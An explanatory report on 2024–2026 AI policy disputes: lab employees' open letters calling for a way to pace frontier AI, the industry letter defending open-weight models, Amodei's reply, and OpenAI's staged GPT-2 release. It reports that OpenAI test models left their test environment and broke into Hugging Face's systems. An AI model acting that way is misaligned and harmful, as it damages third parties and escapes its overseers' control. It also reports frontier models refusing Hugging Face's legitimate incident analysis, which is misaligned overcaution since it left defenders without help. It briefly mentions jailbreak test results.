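Anthropic first raised specific concerns about the bill and asked for changes. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reports that, after the legislature amended the bill, Dario Amodei wrote that it was "substantially improved" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. He added that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill worrying or ambiguous. This qualified assessment was still useful to the bill's supporters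 because it came from a company that would have had to comply.

On 9 September 2024, while the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) named Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, and Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, among the signatories. Rob Keele, the head of legal at Musk's xAI, also signed.

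The employees repeated a warning many outsiders had already given, that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure. They added that it was "feasible and appropriate" for labs to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. People who had built these models were well placed to comment on the opponents' argument that the bill's requirements were too burdensome. The count of 120 signatories is less informative than it seems, because it mixes people whose employers opposed the bill with people who had already left or whose employer had come round to it.

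Newsom vetoed the bill 20 days later. The employees had relevant expertise but no particular leverage over him. He was also hearing from Nancy Pelosi, the mayor of San Francisco and the US Chamber of Commerce, who all opposed the bill.

### What prompted "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026 with almost ten times as many signatures as the 2024 statement, and had more than 1,300 by early August.

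A week before the launch, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. OpenAI said the unreleased model involved was a research prototype that it had never planned to release and had since deactivated. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, Nolan reported. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls, but had not confirmed whether the incident met the threshold.

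The incident explains the letter's timing better than the signers' motives. Only one of the 70 comments published on launch day mentions it, by Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, who called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign". The organisers had probably started before the incident, since a week is very little time to agree on a text and recruit over a thousand people. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause when it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code.

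Many of the comments are about this kind of automation. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments, and that this has significantly sped up progress. His colleague Alex Cloud wrote his own code a year earlier but now gives Claude high-level instructions and lets it run the experiments. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that politicians often suspect claims about AI's abilities are marketing, while people inside the labs argue over whether AI will advance beyond human control "in two years or four".

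These accounts would have been hard for outsiders to supply, but they are the impressions of people who chose to comment, and a researcher who feels much faster may be a poor judge of how much faster the whole lab is moving. David Krueger, founder of the AI nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that many people at the labs probably had a "general sense of uneasiness" with several causes.

### Who signed and who did not

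*Pacing the Frontier* lists senior people from five companies near the top. Joseph appears further down.

| Company | Senior signers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer; Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, co-founders; Nicholas Joseph, head of pretraining |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer; Saachi Jain, head of safety; Dean Ball, head of strategic futures; Wojciech Zaremba, co-founder, now at the OpenAI Foundation |
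| Google DeepMind | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, vice-president for AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, vice-president for AI research; Summer Yue, director of alignment and risk |
| Thinking Machines | John Schulman, chief scientist |

Anthropic's chief executive signed, but the most senior signers at OpenAI and Meta were the people who run research. Neither Altman nor Mark Zuckerberg signed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is also not listed among the prominent signers. A few employees of other companies signed, including some at Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral.

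Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, who had signed "Right to Warn" under their own names in 2024, also signed the 2026 letter. Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind, and Ziegler, a former OpenAI employee, had joined Anthropic. Signing was much less risky than in 2024, because "Right to Warn" had asked the labs to give up legal power over their staff, while the 2026 letter was also signed by Ziegler's own chief executive.

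No leader of xAI signed, and none of its staff seemed to have signed either. They may have been cautious because SpaceX, which now owns xAI, fired employees over a letter in 2022, though that letter, unlike this one, criticised Musk personally. The organisers may instead have had few contacts at xAI.

### How the companies responded

Anthropic gave the clearest endorsement. "We support this petition, signed by our CEO, several co-founders, and senior staff," it wrote in a statement reproduced by thezvi, adding that its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the same need. The letter's closing request mentions only pacing. Anthropic went slightly further in its comment to CNN, saying it wanted tools to pace development "including the ability to slow it" (Gold, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

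OpenAI's statement was more distant. The company predicted that AI development might one day accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". It hoped to help develop the tools for this with the government, other labs and "the open-source community". OpenAI had just signed the letter in defence of open weights, and many supporters of open models see pacing as a threat to those models. OpenAI seems to have mentioned the open-source community to reassure these supporters while backing its own researchers.

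Altman was more direct than his company. In a podcast interview on the day the letter appeared, he said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt to new capabilities. The next day he told reporters that he had discussed the need for this with White House officials. Altman did not sign the letter, but given these statements, that is poor evidence that he opposed its request.

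Meta declined to comment, although 62 of its employees, including its chief scientist, had signed by the end of the first day. That day Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. He also told The New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". He was not replying to the letter, and someone could oppose tight control but still want a way to slow AI in an emergency. But his remarks make it hard to read the chief scientist's signature as a sign of Meta's policy.

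Google did not immediately respond to CNN and doesn't seem to have issued a statement later. The nearest thing to a company position is a proposal Hassabis made two weeks before the letter. He called for a US watchdog that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, cited his support for the ability to slow down when she explained why she signed. Altman and Musk had both endorsed Hassabis's idea of an international standards body, so Google's silence probably doesn't mean it was hostile to the letter.

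### How far the signers disagreed

In comments on the launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted the world to slow the race in order to survive, while Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly handled attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. The other comments cover much of the range between these two views.

Several signers wanted a slowdown soon. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every future he could see without one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might "urgently want" an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but he wanted the option to slow down because automated research could make it dangerous within a couple of years. Song called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be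 necessary.

They also disagreed about how likely a disaster is. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected AI to turn out well but took the chance of a catastrophe seriously. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes Drake Thomas of Anthropic as putting the chance of an outcome at least about as bad as human extinction at around 40%. Thomas warned that his number was very rough and changed from day to day. Someone with Kratzer's view might want pacing as insurance, while someone with Thomas's might want to start using it at once.

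The word "pacing" meant different things to different signers. Ball explained that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", so AI progress could speed up considerably from its July 2026 rate and still count as paced. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted the industry to move more of its effort into safety, rather than do less research. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but noted that the ability to pace the frontier needed a much clearer definition.

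China was another source of disagreement. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that the greater danger was an arms race between countries. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google was more hopeful because China had signaled that it wanted to cooperate on safety. Ball thought an agreement between the two countries would be enough to begin with. These differences matter for the design of the tools, because Moore's conditions would rule out a slowdown that began with American labs alone, while Zhao's comment suggests that those labs might be the easiest place to start.

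Some signers worried about who would control restrictions on AI. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave a "conflicted endorsement" because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted governments with such powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands, and he wanted people to work on better ones before a crisis. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI pointed out that rules covering only public models might "slow access without slowing the frontier", because labs could keep their most advanced systems private. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic was less willing to rely on voluntary measures and called for binding regulation immediately.

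The letter left all these questions open. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the text was "softpedaling". He suspected readers would take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the one at Hugging Face, while some signers meant AI that replaces humanity. He compared the letter's opening to engineers announcing that a bridge could greatly improve commutes when they are unsure whether it will collapse.

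thezvi defended the ambiguity as the price of so many signatures. The objection still has some force, because inside knowledge is the main thing employees can add to a public debate, and this letter contained very little of it. thezvi also passed on a point from the policy researcher Tim Fist, that the letter gave lawmakers no conclusive evidence about the risks or the speed of progress. Lawmakers had to trust the signers' positions and reputations, or read the comments.

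In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to demand that their companies pause development at once. He supported the demand by citing the companies' own top scientists, who had called for what he termed "a pause button". Employees who sign a mild letter can't control how outsiders use it against their employers. Hadfield, for instance, had signed to make a pause possible but thought it was too early for one.

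Other critics asked why the signers didn't act themselves. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. This is a fair challenge to Amodei, who has the authority to stop Anthropic's work. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that he wrote an essay in September urging companies to slow down together. The challenge is less fair to an engineer, who can stop only by moving to other work or quitting, and the lab may soon replace anyone who does.

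Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in August that nobody should be doing research to make frontier models more capable, because the situation was very dangerous. He thought even one person's decision to stop was worthwhile, since it would make it easier for others to do the same. thezvi did not agree yet, but he was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Resigning shows more commitment than signing a letter, but the person also loses access to information about the lab's work.

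## The companies' letter for open weights, and Anthropic's refusal to sign

In the same week that lab employees asked for a way to slow AI development, many of their employers were campaigning against limits on open-weight models. Supporters of open models had already made most of the same arguments in two letters in 2023, when some of the largest companies opposed them.

### Two letters from 2023

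Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which had 1,821 signers, conceded that malicious people could abuse open models but said the same was true of proprietary technology. It called the belief that only tight proprietary control could protect society from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The signers included Yann LeCun, the security expert Bruce Schneier and government ministers from France and Taiwan. The statement acknowledged that its signers disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models. That disagreement may be why it backed openness in general and did not oppose any particular rule.

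The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to President Biden about the executive order he had signed on 30 October 2023, under which the government would develop guidelines for testing and approving AI models. The heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify signed the firm's letter, according to Press Herald. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, argued that having to report to the government would make AI harder and more expensive to develop, and that the order could hurt open-source developers. The letter also claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. Casado later admitted that this claim was false.

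Critics of regulation suspected Google, Microsoft and OpenAI of welcoming rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. When asked for comment, a Microsoft spokesperson pointed to testimony in which the company's president, Brad Smith, supported AI licensing by an independent government body. Chris Padilla of IBM accused Microsoft of raising fears about open source to achieve regulatory capture, and told Fortune (2023) that Microsoft had always opposed open-source programs that could compete with Windows or Office.

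By 2026 Microsoft and IBM were signing the same letter. Microsoft had already changed course by supporting open-source AI in a joint statement with Andreessen Horowitz. Neowin's *Microsoft and A16z offer policy ideas for AI startups* called this support surprising, given Microsoft's close relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI had also shifted its position, with Altman conceding in 2025 that the company may have been on the "wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025).

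The US government had so far not restricted open models. O'Brien (2024), in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, reported that the Biden administration saw no need to do so, at least for the time being.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

In mid-July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the company said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the release worried investors and prompted talk in Washington of a crackdown on Chinese AI.

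Parts of the Trump administration had wanted restrictions for some time. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials considered four measures in 2025. The Commerce Department could add Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would effectively bar Americans from using their models without a licence, or use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models. Security agencies could issue a warning discouraging companies from using those models. The White House could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four measures, but some of them had since left.

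On 22 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and Entity List designations over "industrial-scale distillation attacks", according to Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) notes that the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on China's own open-weight models, so action by either government could reduce the supply.

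*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which appeared on 24 July, defends open models as a source of American strength. It does not mention China or Moonshot, although the measures under discussion were aimed at Chinese models. An official could therefore agree with the whole letter and still ban Kimi K3, provided that American open models stayed legal.

The signers could answer that such a ban would remove most of the best open models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, while Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Some signers defended Chinese models outside the letter. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that American firms should be allowed to use them and that talk of Chinese backdoors was a misconception.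 Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, told Forlini that a ban would "create an awful precedent" (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

### Who signed, and when

Tom's Hardware sorted the 25 launch signers by business and found chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security firms, and investors. The signers that develop models, such as Meta and Mistral, already published weights. Tom's Hardware concluded that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, but Microsoft, one of the signers, sells OpenAI's models through its cloud.

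OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, 25 and 26 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. OpenAI apparently signed first, since TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported its signature while Google was still missing. SpaceX had not signed at launch, although Elon Musk gave the letter his "full support" that day, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. His AI business had joined by 27 July, according to Raymond (2026) in *OpenAIやGoogle、「オープンウェイトAI規制反対」の共同書簡に署名*. Amazon had still not signed according to Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026), published on 27 July, but it was among the 235 signers that Willison (2026) counted on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*.

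The late signers gave few reasons. Altman wrote on launch day that he was "glad to see this" and wanted the United States to win with both open-weight and proprietary models. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said he was very happy to support the campaign. Amazon does not seem to have given a reason, and none of the four has said why it did not sign at the start.

OpenAI had made a fuller case earlier, in *Open weights and AI for all*. It argued that the country whose models are most widely adopted shapes the standards others follow, which makes AI models "a form of soft power". On that view, a strong Chinese open model is a reason to publish more American ones.

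The list had about 50 names by 27 July and later grew to more than 270. Some reports mix up counts from different dates. PPC Land, for instance, gives 77 signers for 24 July, which must be a later count.

### The argument and the reply

Dario Amodei published his answer on 27 July. He first denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, then went through the letter's claims and accepted several of them.

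| Subject | The open-weights letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices | Agrees |
| Competition | Rivalry spreads to cloud services, chips and applications, and costs fall | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
| Customer control | Organisations keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees |
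| Released weights | Developers lose control of them, and modified versions are hard to trace, but prohibition is the wrong response | Agrees about the risk and about prohibition; wants tests before release |
| Defence | Defenders need models comparable to those attackers use | Doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers |
| Inspection | Many outside researchers can find weaknesses and develop safeguards | Doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
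| Distillation | A common technique; targeted rules should deal with unlawful uses | Agrees about targeted rules; wants a crackdown on industrial-scale operations |

Amodei also opposes a ban, but his reasons differ from the signers' and don't depend on the letter's claims. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Rules about open weights would not help, because such a government could train the model in secret and never publish it. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may well increase these risks, but that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would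 not reduce them, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

The disagreement is therefore about safety, not the letter's economic claims. It matters most where the signers admit that nobody can control released weights. They still conclude that governments should not restrict open models, and they rely on their claims about defence and inspection to justify that conclusion. If both claims were false, the benefits of cheaper and more flexible AI would have to justify the risk on their own.

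Amodei's wording makes the letter sound more certain than it is. The signers wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that open models "broaden defensive capability". They did not write that openness *necessarily* helps safeguards, or that defenders gain more than attackers. But their argument depends on something close to the second claim, because helping defenders a little is a poor reason to publish a model that helps attackers a lot.

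### Whether open models favour defenders

The best evidence for the letter's view came from Hugging Face, one of its launch signers, after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to help analyse the attack logs, which meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. The frontier models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help reconstruct the sequence of events, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The team estimated that this took hours, when it would usually take days.

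Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that Anthropic's Fable 5 was one of the models that refused, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. He added that the closed models were also slower and more expensive. Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, so the stolen credentials and the attacker's data never left the company.

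The case shows that a defender may need a model that will not refuse, and may need to run it locally. A closed lab can meet the first need by giving trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost* reports that OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into such a programme. The analyst Shrenik Kothari told CNA that labs should control who gets which abilities, not simply remove their safeguards. But a company under attack has no time to apply for access, and Hugging Face advised other defenders to have their own capable model ready beforehand. Keeping sensitive data in-house is also harder with a closed model.

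This is one company's account of one incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models. It also provides little evidence about attackers. The intruders were closed models whose refusals OpenAI had reduced for a test, so the incident is good evidence that closed models are not safe by default, but not that open ones are safer. A model that doesn't refuse defenders probably won't refuse criminals either. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports an evaluation in which testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) on a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. It answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

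Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, gave CNA the strongest version of the defenders' argument. He said that if attackers already have capable models, rules that restrict legitimate defenders put them at a disadvantage. This is convincing for models that anyone can already download. A ban on American companies using GLM 5.2 would have hurt Hugging Face without stopping criminals from using the model. But Amodei also opposed that kind of ban. He and the signers disagree about whether a developer should be free to publish the next model untested, when it is more capable than anything attackers can now download. Hugging Face's experience is much less relevant to that question.

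Nvidia went further than the letter on 27 July, when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other companies. The alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It accepts that people can misuse open models but argues, as Axios reported, that such risks are not unique to them. That is true, but the size of the risks may still differ between open and closed models.

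Amodei's counter-example is that a sufficiently capable model could, he worries, help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. In cybersecurity, a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days, but defenders against a pandemic would have to develop, test and manufacture a treatment or vaccine, then persuade people to take it. Giving both sides the same model would not make the contest equal, because a model cannot do most of the defenders' work.

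The letter does not mention biology, so it does not address this concern, which leaders of some of the companies that signed it share. In June 2026, Altman, Amodei, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, Meta's Alexandr Wang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed another letter, urging Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, according to TechYes. They warned of a "real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei agree for once* reported.

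That letter also suggests a different remedy, screening DNA orders, which restricts materials rather than models. Screening would help most if attackers had to order their DNA from a company that checks. Amodei's example assumes that the materials are widely available, in which case screening might not be enough. He doesn't claim to know that models have reached the point his example describes, and he wants them tested to find out. On present evidence, the letter's claim about defence is plausible for cybersecurity but largely unsupported for biology.

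### Safety through inspection

The letter compares open models to open-source software, where thousands of programmers can read the code and find mistakes. Mozilla's statement made a similar argument in 2023. The comparison has two weaknesses. First, programmers can read source code and see what it does, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that they can't read in the same way. The false claim in Andreessen Horowitz's letter shows how easy it is to overlook this difference. Second, a correction helps only if people install it, and someone who wants a model's help with a weapon has good reason not to.

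Outside researchers gain a lot from having a model's weights, because they can run any test they like without the developer's permission, retrain the model and study its internal workings. Amodei mentioned recent research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on ways of training models in modules, which might make open-weight models safer. He therefore accepts that the letter's claim could turn out to be true, but objects to assuming that it will.

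The letter is more convincing when it warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya. Publishing the weights is one way to let outsiders examine a model, but a government institute or an independent evaluator can also test a closed model under supervision, without giving everyone else a permanent copy.

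Mishcon de Reya draws a more useful distinction from work by the UK AI Security Institute. It considers how close a model is to the frontier in dangerous abilities, not just whether its weights are open. It finds the case for restricting weights much stronger once models consistently exceed expert humans at hacking. Amodei could accept this, since he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Many of the letter's signers probably could too, since they objected only to "premature" restrictions, though the letter does not explain when a restriction would stop being premature.

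### The dispute over distillation

The letter's longest request to policymakers concerns distillation, which developers routinely use to make a small, cheap model imitate a larger one. Tom's Hardware pointed out that this is the only part of the letter that isn't about open weights. The signers asked the government not to confuse distillation with "misappropriation", and to deal with unlawful copying from closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures.

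What US officials were saying about China helps explain the passage. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Washington confronts China’s open-source models* that American labs regard Chinese open models as "essentially stolen goods". In April the White House had promised to help labs detect unauthorised extraction from their models, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). TechRadar reported that in July, around the time of the letter, the White House accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy and credited its improvement to an original architecture, according to 吕 (2026) in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默*, on the Chinese business news site Yicai.

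Bessent said that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems. If so, those systems probably learned from text that American models had written. That would not by itself prove an organised operation, because any developer that trains on web pages will collect some of this text. Heavy use of many fake accounts would be stronger evidence. Anthropic bans accounts that it catches distilling on an industrial scale but, as PPC Land noted, it admits in the footnotes to Amodei's post that it can often identify them only after they have collected a great deal.

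Amodei wrote that the letter's "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" are what he had in mind too, though the two sides would probably disagree about how broad those frameworks should be. Existing law gives little guidance. Mishcon de Reya considered copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition and breach of contract, and found that none fits well. It thinks breach of contract is usually the best claim, since a lab's customers agree to its terms of service, but those terms do not bind anyone who never agreed to them.

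Anthropic's critics also accuse it of hypocrisy. The company paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, and Axios reported that critics think this puts it in a poor position to complain about theft. The charge weakens any moral complaint about taking others' work without permission. Amodei's main argument, however, is that distillation lets Chinese labs stay within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips than they would otherwise need. The charge has less force against that argument, because this could be a security problem even if Anthropic is being hypocritical.

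### Anthropic's three alternatives

Amodei proposed three measures in place of a ban. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. He also wants policies to deter industrial-scale distillation, and a requirement that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

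The first two target Chinese labs whether or not they publish their weights. But the strongest open models come from those labs. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. If chip controls and action on distillation worked as Amodei hopes, American companies would have weaker free models to choose from, even though no law would forbid them to use any. This is the best argument for suspecting that his alternatives would have some of the effects of a ban.

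How well these measures would work depends partly on what made Kimi K3 strong. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that its labs stay close through distillation. If K3's strength came mainly from a better design, as Moonshot maintains, stopping distillation would slow its successors less than he expects. Mishcon de Reya thinks only chips can realistically be controlled, because they are scarce and physical, while anyone can copy software at almost no cost.

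Mandatory testing is the measure that bears most directly on open weights, but Amodei does not specify what should happen when a model fails. The developer of a closed model could add filters, restrict access and try again. The developer of an open model would have to assume that some users will remove its safeguards, so a fair test would examine the model without them. An open model could then fail where an equally capable closed model passed. For models near the frontier, a rule that treats open and closed models alike might therefore prohibit open release in practice, even without an explicit ban. Amodei would presumably reply that a model that is unsafe without its safeguards ought to fail.

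He does address the cost to small developers. The industry proposals he praises would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure, but notes that a rich lab can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team, and says that AI labs should not set the thresholds alone.

Enforcement is a bigger difficulty, because an American law cannot stop a Chinese company from posting weights on a Chinese website. Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese government took part. He thinks Beijing might, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too. The White House's framework, which Axios described in early August, is far from what he wants. It makes review of closed models voluntary and explicitly leaves released open models unrestricted. One person familiar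 with the discussions said that the framework relied on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and that "China doesn't care about that".

### What commercial interest explains

Several reporters noticed that a company's position on open weights tends to follow from what it sells. The largest closed labs are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, partly by designing their own, so Forlini expects users of open models to become more important customers for Nvidia. Nvidia had announced in March that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that could never afford to train a large model. Replit builds its product on other companies' models, and Catasta welcomed the "price pressure" that Chinese models could bring.

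Microsoft's interests are more mixed, since it is OpenAI's largest shareholder but also sells computing for open models. 吕 interprets its signature as a hedge against depending on a single closed supplier. Jamal reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* that Microsoft's chief executive was among the business leaders who had complained about the cost of closed models.

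Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public. Free models of similar quality would threaten its prices. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that after Anthropic declined to sign, David Sacks and others accused it of using safety to protect its business. Sacks had already accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' anonymous sources said that labs or their allies approached the administration every few months with an idea for banning open models. The source did not name the labs, so this does not show that Amodei's denial that he supports a ban was false.

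The commercial explanation fits OpenAI and Google almost as well as it fits Anthropic. Both sell mostly closed models, and OpenAI was preparing for a share sale of its own. On 25 July, 吕 took OpenAI's absence from the letter as proof that it was defending its commercial barriers, but OpenAI signed that weekend. If the commercial explanation accounted equally well for OpenAI staying out and for OpenAI joining, it would not explain much.

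Forlini suggests that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and a ban on Chinese models would have extended that kind of control. But government intervention had hurt Anthropic far more, since export controls had just forced two of its models off the market. If fear of the government were the main reason to sign, Anthropic should have been among the first to do so.

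Signing was easy, which probably explains more. The letter did not oblige OpenAI or Google to publish anything, and both already had some stake in open models. Google also earns money from cloud computing, whichever models its customers run. By signing, they avoided a public quarrel with Nvidia, Microsoft and Sacks. Signing would have been just as easy for Anthropic, which could have kept selling closed models and avoided a week of bad publicity, so its refusal is harder to explain by money. Axios attributed the difference partly to temperament, because Anthropic is more willing than OpenAI to confront people openly even when the two companies' views are close. Amodei's stated reason also fits. He thought two of the letter's claims might be false, and signing would have endorsed them.

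None of this proves that his motives are pure. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and insisted that this had never been his goal, but the measures he does support would also make it harder for Anthropic's cheapest rivals to compete. He has held these views for years, but his company has sold closed models for most of that time, so his consistency does little to show whether he is motivated by belief or commercial interest. A better test would come if an open-weight model close to the frontier passed the kind of examination he proposes, because Anthropic's safety argument would then favour the release but its commercial interest would not.

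## How companies explain limits on their own releases

Anthropic declined to sign the open-weights letter because of the risks it saw in models that other companies might publish. Labs also hold back their own models, though they can lose customers by doing so. Their public statements tend to mix three reasons: people might misuse the model, the model might do something nobody asked for, and the company has a commercial or legal interest in waiting. Companies readily discuss the dangers but rarely mention their own interest, so their actions are often better evidence of their reasons than their statements are.

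### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a short prompt with a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would not release the full model because people could use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It gave fake news articles, impersonation and automated phishing as examples. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the training data and code. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among those who wrote the post.

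OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It called its decision to limit the release an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

In May 2019 OpenAI published a version with 345 million parameters and shared two larger ones with partners in AI and security research. It published a larger version in August and the full model in November.

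Some critics of the decision pointed out that Photoshop had also made fakery easier without causing a disaster. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to generate and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

By August, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had published, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Its partners' research suggested that the model's output could be as credible as New York Times articles. Five other groups had already replicated the full model, though some also chose to release theirs in stages. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating.

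The delay may have prevented some harm, or the model may never have been very dangerous, so the lack of misuse does not show whether OpenAI was right. The five replications show that withholding a model gains only a little time if others know how to build it.

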